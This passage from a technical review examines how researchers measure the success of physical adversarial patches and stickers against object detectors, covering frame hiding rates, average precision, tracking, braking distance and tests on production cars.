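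The October paper reported no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector, although it did not claim that detectors were immune. Both groups produced such evidence within two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, though the changes to the image had to be large. The RP2 team adapted its method to detectors in a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). It used YOLO's default threshold of 0.25 and counted an attack as successful if the detector either mislabeled the sign or did not detect it.

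The note gave no success rate. It described a few pictures and a short video in which YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post from that month (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), put that distance at 3 to 4 feet, too close for a car to stop in time. If YOLO missed the sign in almost every earlier frame, as the post reports, the attack would also have defeated the majority vote that the Illinois group had proposed in July. However, one stickered sign in a short video is too little evidence to estimate how often the attack would work.

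### How the first detector attacks counted success

Three early papers then quantified the success of physical attacks on detectors, all using stop signs. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, printed complete stop signs with altered red areas, leaving the white lettering intact. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tested a full-size poster and a pair of stickers. Zhao and colleagues put stickers on a real sign for their hiding attack and printed a poster for their appearing attack.

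| | Chen and colleagues | Eykholt and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector attacked | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN |
| Confidence threshold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 in tests on other detectors |
| Images counted | 15 photographs per sign, plus one video each of 367 to 445 frames | Videos of 215 to 247 frames | Videos, mostly of 600 to 1,000 frames |
| Distance | 5 to 40 feet; videos start about 200 feet away | From 30 feet until the sign leaves the picture | 1 to 25 meters |
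| Goal | Targeted and untargeted | Untargeted hiding; appearing attack tested briefly | Untargeted hiding; targeted appearing |
| Main result | 87% targeted, 93% untargeted | 85.6% indoors, 72.5% outdoors (poster) | Up to 92.4% |

Chen et al. and Eykholt et al. both chose thresholds below the default, which makes hiding harder because weaker boxes still count as detections. Chen et al. said they used 0.3 instead of 0.5 to be stricter with themselves. But when Eykholt et al. ran their videos through Faster R-CNN, they kept its default of 0.8, which makes hiding easier. Indoors, the poster scored 85.6% against YOLOv2 and 85.9% against Faster R-CNN. Because the thresholds differed, these similar scores are not evidence that the two detectors are equally vulnerable.

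Eykholt and colleagues counted a frame as a success if it contained no "stop sign" box. Any such box made the frame a failure, however badly placed it was. Outdoors, the stickers succeeded in 63.5% of frames against YOLOv2 and 18.9% against Faster R-CNN. Many of the failures against YOLOv2 came when the sign was partly out of the picture and only some of the sticker pattern was visible. Ending the video a little earlier would probably have given a higher rate for the same stickers.

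For the appearing attack, they put stickers on a wall and a cupboard and counted the frames in which YOLOv2 detected a stop sign. The share ranged from 25% to 79% across videos. They noted that a real car would base its decisions on more than a few frames, and left open whether the attacks would work on a complete system. Later studies, such as *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving* (2023), took up that question.

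Zhao and colleagues measured success as the share of a video's frames in which the attack "successfully fools the object detector." Their hiding attack worked better at longer range, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 meters and 70% at 10 to 15 meters, averaged over four viewing angles. Their appearing attack worked best at close range. A single percentage for a whole video therefore depends on how long the camera spends at each distance.

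The 92.4% in the table comes from an indoor test of the hiding attack on YOLOv3. Outdoors, the rate was 53%. It rose to 76.6% when the researchers filmed the sign without its pole, probably because the detector had learned to associate stop signs with poles. In tests from a moving car, the rates for hiding were between 60% and 75%.

Zhao and colleagues also reported the success rate in the best 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds of video, at distances of more than 10 meters. They reasoned that missing an object for that long could cause a wrong decision. Outdoors, most of their sticker designs fooled YOLOv3 in over 50% of all frames and in at least 93% of the best 100. The best-100 rate is more relevant to driving decisions than a total over scattered frames. But the researchers choose the best window after seeing the results, and it may not cover the stretch of road where the car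 has to start braking.

### When a stop sign becomes a person

Chen and colleagues designed one sign to be detected as a "person" and another as a "sports ball". For each photograph, they looked at the label with the highest score, and also counted an untargeted success if no box scored at least 0.3. Their published results are detailed enough to apply other rules to the same images.

| What counts as success | "Person" sign, 15 photographs | "Person" sign, 405 video frames | "Sports ball" sign, 15 photographs | "Sports ball" sign, 445 video frames |
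| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's label has the highest score | 13 (87%) | 190 (47%) | 6 (40%) | 160 (36%) |
| No "stop sign" box | 12 (80%) | 404 (99.8%) | 14 (93%) | 445 (100%) |
| No box of any class | 1 (7%) | 214 (53%) | 0 (0%) | 284 (64%) |

The "sports ball" sign has a success rate of 40%, 93% or 0% in the same 15 photographs, depending on whether the goal is to make the detector label it "sports ball", to hide the stop sign, or to leave no box at all. In eight of the photographs, the detector labeled the sign "cake", which is a success only if the goal is to hide the stop sign. In two photographs of the "person" sign, the detector returned both a "person" box and a lower-confidence "stop sign" box. Chen and colleagues count these as successes, but a car that stops whenever it receives a "stop sign" box would have stopped.

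The pattern was different in the videos, which Chen and colleagues filmed from a car moving at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector almost never reported the altered signs as stop signs, but in more than half of the frames it reported nothing in their place. An ordinary stop sign stood next to the altered one and the detector found it in every frame, so distance alone does not explain the misses. A third sign, designed without a target label, succeeded in 73% of the photographs but in every frame of its video.

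Chow and colleagues' vanishing rate would depend on the size of the wrong box. Chen and colleagues note that the "sports ball" sign looks as if someone had painted a ball on its upper right corner, and that the detector identifies this part as the ball. A small box around the corner would overlap the whole sign by much less than 0.5, so the stop sign would count as vanished, but it would not if the detector drew a "person" box around the entire sign.

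For a car that has to stop, the most useful of these counts is the share of frames with no "stop sign" box. Chen and colleagues concede that most safety-critical systems probably have no reason to detect sports balls, and software that ignores that class would treat a "sports ball" box like an empty frame. A "person" box might make the car brake for someone at the side of the road, but the hiding rate for stop signs would still count that frame as a success for the attacker.

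## Measuring the fall in average precision

The patch in the ten-frame approach has a hiding rate of 90% at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a lower rate at 0.25. Average precision (AP) covers the detector's whole ranked list of boxes, so a tester does not have to choose between the two thresholds. Patch researchers use it more than any other measure. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier methods for making patches that also work on detectors the attacker has never had access to. Eight of them were evaluated with mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over object classes.

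The fall in AP is popular partly because detection researchers already rank detectors by AP, so it measures an attack's damage on a familiar scale. AP also uses the scores only to rank the boxes, so halving every score would leave AP unchanged but raise the hiding rate at a threshold of 0.5 to almost 100%. This matters when comparing detectors whose default thresholds range from 0.25 to 0.8.

False boxes with high enough scores also lower AP, so AP can reflect the effect of an attack like the one in Feng and colleagues' simulator test, which mostly added false boxes.

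### From a ranked list to one number

To compute AP for one class, a tester pools the predicted boxes for that class from all test images and sorts them from highest to lowest confidence. The tester then goes down the list, marking each box as a true or false positive and recording the precision and recall up to that point. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

The table does this for the patch run of the ten-frame example, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and one ground-truth box per frame.

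| Rank | Frame | Confidence | Correct box? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.75 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.65 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.60 | no | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.55 | no | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.40 | yes | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.35 | yes | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.30 | yes | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.4 |
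| 8 | 2 | 0.20 | yes | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 | yes | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.6 |

Recall stops at 0.6 because three boxes are in the wrong place and frame 10 has none.

There are two common ways to turn this list into an area. Plain summation multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that rank:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall after the k-th box. Only true positives raise recall, so only ranks 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 contribute. The result is 0.1 × (1.00 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.57 + 0.63 + 0.67) = 38%.

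Interpolated AP replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. This smooths out the dips that a few false boxes cause in the middle of the list. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on satellite and aerial images, gives this version. Here the best precision from recall 0.2 onward is 0.67, at rank 9, so AP is 0.1 × (1.00 + 5 × 0.67) = 43%.

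In the control run with the blank sheet, all ten boxes are correct, so precision stays at 100%. Recall reaches 100%, and AP is 100% by either method, even though the detector gave the pedestrian a confidence of only 0.10 and 0.15 in the first two frames, far too low for most systems to act on. The low-confidence boxes matter even more in the patch run, where interpolated AP would be 27% instead of 43% without the boxes in frames 1 and 2.

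Printed formulas are not always reliable. Cao and colleagues give the plain sum with an extra division by the number of terms, which, taken literally, would score the patch run below 5%. The extra division is probably a misprint, but a reader who wants to check a result needs the code or a full description of the rule.

Researchers also define mAP differently. Mei and colleagues define it as the mean of AP over classes, which testers often average again over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues note that definitions vary and use the name only for the mean over IoU thresholds. With only one class, the mean over classes equals that class's AP, which is why *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports AP for "person" alone.

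### The confidence threshold inside AP

In principle, AP needs no single threshold, but evaluation software usually drops boxes below some minimum score before computing it. This cuts off the right-hand end of the precision-recall curve, so AP can only fall or stay the same. If the tester drops every box below 0.5 in the ten-frame example, the patch run keeps only the boxes at ranks 1 to 4, one of which is correct, and its AP is 10%. The control run loses its boxes from the first two frames, and its AP is 80%.

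In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) designed a patch that hides objects elsewhere in the picture without touching them. They tested it against YOLOv3 on COCO images and compared it with the patch from *DPatch* (2018), an earlier attack with a similar aim. Because the minimum score has a large effect on mAP, they reported every result at three settings: 0.001, which is used for the detector's usual published result; 0.1, which they used during validation; and 0.5, the default for real-time detection.

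The original DPatch method allowed color values outside the range valid for an image, so nobody could print its patches. Lee and Kolter therefore also compared the two methods with colors restricted to that range. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for these printable versions, with the drops calculated from their reported values.

| Minimum confidence | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch | Drop from their patch, in points | Relative drop |
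| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% | 41.6 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% | 39.9 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% | 33.7 | 82% |

Lee and Kolter's patch is far stronger than DPatch at every setting, so the threshold does not affect their main conclusion, but it does change the size of the effect. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the detector's average precision by 14.5 points even with no patch in the picture. The printable DPatch lowers it by about as much, between 14.1 and 15.8 points depending on the setting.

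Their paper concludes that the attack takes YOLOv3 from 55.4% mAP to single digits. This is true of the unprintable version, which reduced mAP to 0.25% at the 0.001 threshold. On the full validation set, the printable patch reached single digits (7.2%) only at the 0.5 threshold, where the detector starts from 40.9%, so the 7.2% is not comparable with the 55.4%.

### The detector's own boxes as ground truth

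Many patch papers use the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth, instead of human annotations, so clean AP is 100% by construction. They then add the patch and run the detector again.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used average precision to test a patch for hiding people from YOLOv2. They designed the patch as a cardboard square, about 40 centimeters wide, that an intruder could hold in front of the body. For the measurements, they pasted patches onto people in INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs. They plotted precision-recall curves for the clean images, for a patch of random noise, and for three optimized patches. One optimized patch minimized the objectness score, another the score for the class "person", and the third the product of the two. The objectness patch gave the lowest average precision.

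Thys and colleagues picked a working point, one threshold at which the system might run, because a curve does not show how many intruders would get through. They drew a diagonal across the plot and took the threshold where it crossed the clean curve, 0.4. They measured recall at this threshold and described the loss as the share of alarms that the patch would prevent.

| Images | Recall at the working point |
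| --- | --- |
| Clean | 100% |
| Random noise patch | 87.14% |
| Patch minimizing the class score | 77.58% |
| Patch minimizing the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Patch minimizing objectness | 26.46% |

The best patch hid about 74% of the people that YOLOv2 had found, and a square of random noise hid 13%. The class-score patch looks weak because it lowered recall by only about ten points more than the noise did.

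The 0.4 threshold is less informative than it seems because it probably reflects the cutoff that Thys and colleagues used to generate the reference boxes. The clean curve is perfect by construction, so the diagonal meets it in the corner where precision and recall are both 100%, and the threshold there depends on the lowest score among those boxes. On a curve based on human annotations, the same method would have balanced real misses against real false alarms.

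Mei and colleagues defend the practice by arguing, sensibly, that an attacker should get no credit for objects the detector would have missed anyway. The practice serves the same purpose as the rule in the RP2 road-sign tests that excluded views in which the classifier misread the clean sign. It also saves researchers from drawing boxes by hand, so they can test on any footage.

When a detector's own clean detections serve as the reference set, its clean AP of 100% doesn't show how accurate it was before the attack. Suppose a detector finds 60 of the 100 people in a set of images and also labels five mailboxes as people. The reference set then contains 60 people and five mailboxes, and leaves out the 40 people the detector missed. If the tester also puts patches on the mailboxes and the detector stops labeling them as people, AP falls even though the detector's output has become more accurate.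 A second detector tested on the same images would get a different reference set, so an AP of 20% under attack would be measured against different objects for each detector.

In the ten-frame example, a tester could use the blank-sheet boxes with confidence of at least 0.5 as ground truth. Frames 1 and 2 would then have no reference box, which leaves eight. The table assumes that each patch-run box stays on the same side of the IoU threshold when compared with these reference boxes.

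| Ground truth | Boxes kept | AP, blank sheet | AP, patch | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positions | all, interpolated | 100% | 43% | 57% |
| True positions | all, plain summation | 100% | 38% | 62% |
| True positions | confidence 0.5 or more | 80% | 10% | 88% |
| Blank-sheet boxes | all, interpolated | 100% | 34% | 66% |
| Blank-sheet boxes | confidence 0.5 or more | 100% | 12.5% | 88% |

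Every row uses the same patch, detector and video, so a statement such as "the patch reduced AP to 34%" is incomplete without the source of the ground truth, the minimum confidence and the calculation method, as well as the IoU threshold.

### Low AP without hidden objects

An attacker who wants to hide may not care whether the detector also reports people who don't exist, but AP combines missed people, false detections and misplaced boxes in one number. Cao and colleagues argue that counting misplaced boxes makes attacks look more dangerous than they are.

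*BadDet+* (2026) shows how far a fall in mAP can overstate the success of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a trigger pattern later makes objects vanish. An earlier method of this kind, UBA, had used mAP as its main measure. When UBA was retested on the FCOS detector, mAP on images with the trigger was 4.89%, which suggests almost total success, but the disappearance rate was only 28.65%. On another detector, DINO, mAP was 0.19% and the disappearance rate was 97.88%. The paper concludes that mAP alone is not a reliable sign that such an attack has worked.

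AP can also stay high when an attack sharply lowers a detector's confidence. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested defenses for detectors that find cars in aerial images. Against one detector, an attack patch on the car roof reduced the average confidence in the cars from 0.96 to 0.14, but AP fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. AP stayed high because few false boxes scored above the cars, even at the cars' reduced scores. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector would have left most of these cars out of its output.

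Another version of the detector, trained on images with blacked-out backgrounds, kept an average confidence of 0.59 under attack but had an AP of 0.30 because it produced many false boxes. Wang, Lau and colleagues use average confidence as their main measure because it is closer to the attacker's goal, and add AP where false boxes matter.

Defenders of AP can answer that a detector flooded with false boxes is broken for anyone who relies on it, whatever the attacker intended. This is a good argument when the attacker wants to disable the detector. *DPatch* explicitly treats an attack as more successful the more mAP falls. It even counts a targeted attack as successful when the detector outputs the attacker's chosen label but puts the box in the wrong place, because mAP over all classes still drops from 75.10% to 0.98%. The argument is weaker when the attacker wants to pass a camera unnoticed,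 since the false alarms might alert a guard.

Testers can also remove the effects they don't want to count. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), which studies patches placed away from the objects they are meant to hide, deletes any false box that overlaps the patch before computing AP. Otherwise the attack could lower AP just by making the detector report the patch as an object. A simpler solution is to report each type of error separately. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports mAP alongside the rates of missed objects, false boxes and wrong labels, all at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

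With appearing attacks, a low AP can mean that the defense works. *DisPatch* (2025) tests a defense against such attacks and treats the patch itself as the ground-truth object. A high mAP then means that the detector often detects the fake object, so the defense should lower the mAP. In most papers on hiding attacks, the same low score would mean that the attack succeeded.

### One class among many

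Averaging over classes can make a serious attack look negligible. If a patch hides every stop sign, cutting that class's AP from 80% to zero, and doesn't affect COCO's other 79 classes, mAP falls by only 1 percentage point (80 points averaged over 80 classes).

A large fall in mAP can also hide classes that the detector still partly recognizes. At the 0.5 setting, Lee and Kolter's printable patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 7.2%, but "person" still had an AP of 23.06%, the highest of any class. At the 0.001 setting, "car" had the highest AP, 34.69%. Lee and Kolter suggest that a sign on the sidewalk might one day blind an autonomous car to everything around it, but pedestrians and cars are the objects such a car most needs to detect. The detector's AP for "toaster" was already zero at the 0.5 setting without any patch, so no attack could lower it, but the class still counts for one-eightieth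 of the mean.

Reporting the attacked class separately solves most of this problem. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which attacks models that look for drones in images of radio signals, reports AP for the attacked drone and mAP for all the others. A good attack lowers the first and leaves the second high. Comparing the two scores also shows whether the attack is selective or simply damages the whole image, which a single mean can't show.

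Objects without a patch can hide part of a patch's effect on AP, even within one class. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* places its patch on people with a probability of 0.5, so about half of them carry none, and also puts copies at random positions in the image. If a patch hid every wearer and affected nobody else, AP would still be around half of its clean value. An AP of 45% could therefore mean a nearly perfect patch in that test, but would suggest a much weaker one if everyone wore a patch.

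### Points, percentages and what is left

Researchers report a fall in AP as the AP that remains, the drop in percentage points, or the drop as a share of the clean value. These measures can rank the same results differently. Lee and Kolter's patch does more damage at the 0.001 setting than at 0.5 when the drop is measured in points (41.6 against 33.7), but less when it is measured as a share of the clean value (75% against 82%).

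Many papers first report the AP that remains after the attack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches reduced mAP to 6.95% on INRIA and to 0.40% on COCO. Readers can't tell from these figures how much of the loss is due to the patch unless they know the clean scores. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, give both the remaining mAP and the gap to an earlier attack. A patch they optimized on YOLOv2 alone left seven other detectors with an average mAP of 9.16%, against 36.46% for the patch design of Thys and colleagues, a gap of 27.30 points. When they optimized on YOLOv3 instead, the averages were 40.28% and 57.19%.

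Using the detector's own boxes as ground truth fixes clean AP at 100%, so the drop in percentage points equals the relative drop. If AP falls to 9%, it has dropped by 91 points and by 91%. With human annotations, the two figures can differ and are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues write that their radar patch reduced mAP by 26.8% more than the next best attack. The two scores were 37.2% and 64.0%, a difference of 26.8 percentage points, or 42% relative to 64.0%.

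The relative drop sometimes has another name. *Attack Anything* (2024), which studies patterns placed in the background of a scene, uses "attack success rate" for the drop in detection performance relative to the clean value. By this definition, an attack that lowers mAP from 50% to 10% has a success rate of 80%, although it may not have hidden 80% of the objects. No general formula converts a fall in AP into a share of hidden objects, because AP does not specify the threshold at which the detector runs.

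### AP in tests with printed patches

Most AP figures in this literature come from digital tests. Cao and colleagues found that researchers who also report a success rate use it only for their physical experiments. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch, and Lee and Kolter held theirs up to a webcam, but neither team computed AP for the footage.

The main reason is that AP requires someone to draw a ground-truth box around every object in every frame. The drone study gives this reason for switching measures. In its physical test, it reports the share of missed detections at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, the detectors' mAP on clean data was 94.7%.

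Researchers can measure AP in a physical test if the number of frames is small. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) printed 30 kinds of patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 meters, under five light levels and from many angles, for a total of 540 frames. AP for "person" rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 meters, so the patches lost much of their effect with distance. For their digital tests, they report both AP and the attack success rate. In those tests, AP without any defense averaged 31% across 11 detectors, ranging from 5% on one transformer-based model to 65% on YOLOv7.

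## Counting what happens to the object over a whole approach

The hiding rate and average precision treat every image as a separate case. But a car or surveillance camera records many frames of the same object and acts on the whole sequence, and the result that matters is a single event, such as whether the car stopped. This is the main argument for using an object-level rate instead of a frame-level rate, which counts each frame once. An object-level rate records one success or failure for each physical object, or each approach to it, however many frames show it.

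Counting approaches also gives a more realistic sample size. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, but they all show the same print on the same object in the same light, so an attack that fools the detector in 270 of them counts as one successful approach.

The hard part is choosing a rule that turns a sequence of frames into a single verdict. In the ten-frame example, with confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5, the detector finds the pedestrian only in frame 8 when the patch is present. With the blank sheet, it misses the pedestrian only in frames 1 and 2.

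| Rule | Patch | Blank sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames missed | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Attack succeeds if the detector misses every frame | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Attack succeeds if the detector misses most frames | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Longest unbroken run of misses | 7 frames | 2 frames |

The every-frame rule fits a system that stores a detection and keeps using it. The detection in frame 8 is enough for such a system, so the patch fails. The patch succeeds under the most-frames rule, which is close to the majority vote over recent frames that Lu's group at Illinois proposed in 2017.

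Neither rule accounts for when the detection happens. If the car has to start braking by frame 7 to avoid the pedestrian, a first detection in frame 8 is too late, and the patch has worked even against a system that keeps every detection in memory.

### Tracking and braking distance

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving* tests whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. It covers attacks by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues (2022), in five pairings of attack and detector across four detectors.

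They printed the signs at full size and filmed them with a phone from 45 meters down to 4 meters. They divided this range into nine segments and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per segment. Then they ran a driving simulator in which the car normally detected every stop sign, and randomly deleted detections at the measured miss rates. Tracking, planning and control software, partly taken from the open-source driving systems Apollo and OpenPilot, then drove the car.

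The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine segments. The simulated car never crossed the stop line with any of the five pairings, in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

Tracking is part of the explanation. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames, so that a sign stays in the system's memory when the detector misses it once. It starts a track after a set number of detections in a row and deletes the track after a set number of misses in a row, which are four and six in Apollo. In the ten-frame example, such a tracker would never start a track for the pedestrian with the patch, because the detector finds them only once. The patch would succeed against this tracker, although it fails against a system that stores every detection.

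Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the car's braking distance, which is v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a. At 35 mph and 6 m/s², it is about 20 meters. A car that is tracking the sign at that distance can stop in time, even if the detector misses the sign in every later frame. Misses farther away don't help the attacker if the detector finds the sign again before the braking point. At 30 mph, the braking distance is about 15 meters, and YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 meters away.

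The 71.2% for the attack of Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2 also overstates the attack's effect. YOLOv2 never detected a clean stop sign from more than 20 meters away, so five of the nine segments count as near-perfect successes even though there were no detections for the attack to prevent. In the four nearest segments, the detector missed the attacked sign in 35% of frames on average and the clean sign in 24%.

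Zero violations in ten runs is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The main results list no violations with clean signs at any speed, but the later comparisons leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph under a rule that excludes speeds at which the car also ran clean signs. For YOLOv2, only the result at 25 mph is clear.

The outcome also changed with the car's settings. In a test at 35 mph, the researchers lowered the braking deceleration from 6.0 to 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from 20 to 36 meters. Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with Autoware's, another open-source system.

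The zero result does not hold for every kind of object. The researchers ran the same kind of test on Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, digitally adding its pattern to videos they had recorded. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The rate ranged from zero against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100% against YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

### Redesigning an attack for the critical stretch

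The researchers then developed SysAdv, a different method for optimizing the patches. Earlier methods trained a patch on signs of many apparent sizes, all equally likely. But a sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so during a drive at constant speed it stays small for many frames and grows quickly only at the end. The number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², and SysAdv samples sizes in those proportions. It also trains only on distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

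With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, counting only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Violations, redesigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
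| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% result also needed an extra smoothness term in the training objective. Each change alone helped much less. The new size distribution raised violations to 20%, and the restricted range raised them to 28%.

The frame-level rate ranks some of these attacks in the wrong order. The original attack on YOLOv2 had a rate of 71.2% but never caused a violation. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, even though its rate was lower, at 62.3%. It made the detector miss the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 meters, the distances that mattered most.

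### Ninety passes in production cars

A simulator can't show how the software in a production car handles signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four car models sold in the United States past printed hiding attacks. These cars show the signs they recognize on a display. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

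They used the same three attack methods. None had published code, so they rebuilt all three, consulting the original researchers. Because carmakers keep their software secret, they optimized the patches on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches also working on the cars.

Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Five functions, three attacks and two public detectors give 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. Every car recognized every clean sign in all three passes.

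The attacks worked in all three passes for 2 of the 30 combinations and had no effect in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the patches were not designed for.

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which the study calls C2. One came from Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, at 18.9%. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest, at 89.8%. It worked on none of the cars, although they had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

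With only three passes per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, again at the 95% level. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more passes would probably not change the results, since the detector gets many chances to find the sign on each pass. They also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of them.

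### A memory for signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store detected signs. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. For example, a speed limit appeared on the display just after the car passed the spot.

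Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. These cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took. The study calls this spatial memorization.

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of an approach and always works in the second. The frame-level success rate is 50% for either kind of attack. But the hiding attack fails, because the car stores the real sign in the first half, and the appearing attack succeeds, because the car stores the fake sign in the second.

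Storing signs in memory can't be the whole reason for the drop from 51.6% to 6.67%. All six attacks on the fourth car, C1, failed even though it did not store signs. The only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did store them. The published rates also came from research detectors, so the two figures differ in both the model attacked and the way of counting. The cars' own detectors may have been harder to fool with these patches.

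### SysHA and SysAA

Few researchers can test on several production cars, so Wang and colleagues derived two formulas that estimate the result for a car with sign memory from frame-level rates measured on an ordinary detector. SysHA covers hiding attacks and SysAA covers appearing attacks.

Let d be the distance from which the detector can find a clean sign. The tester divides this distance into n equal segments and measures the frame-level success rate fᵢ in each. Let v be the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The car travels vt in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) separate chances to store the sign.

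A hiding attack has to succeed at all m chances. If they are independent, the probability is the product of the success rates at each. Each measured segment contains m/n of the chances, and the formula assigns all of them the segment's rate fᵢ. The segment therefore contributes fᵢ multiplied by itself m/n times:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n), with m/n = d/(nvt)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance. The probability of failure at one chance is 1 − fᵢ, so:

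SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

If an approach has five equal segments, each with a frame-level rate of 50%, and the car has one chance per segment to store the sign, then m = n = 5. The hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%, and the appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to printed versions of the three hiding attacks, filmed outdoors from 0 to 30 meters and tested on the detectors they were designed for. The table also gives the segment where each attack was weakest.

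| Attack | Average frame-level rate | SysHA | Weakest segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% at 5 to 10 meters |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% at 5 to 10 meters |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% at 15 to 20 meters |

Distant segments can't inflate SysHA. If the sign is too far away for the detector to find, the segment's rate is 100%, so including it only multiplies SysHA by 1. Each such segment does, however, raise the frame-level average.

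SysHA is very sensitive to t, the time a car needs to store a sign, however, and the tests on parked cars showed only that t is at most one second. The published values, including the 45.1%, are averages over t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For the attack of Zhao and colleagues at 25 mph, the formula gives 66% if t is 1 second and 0.02% if t is 0.05 seconds.

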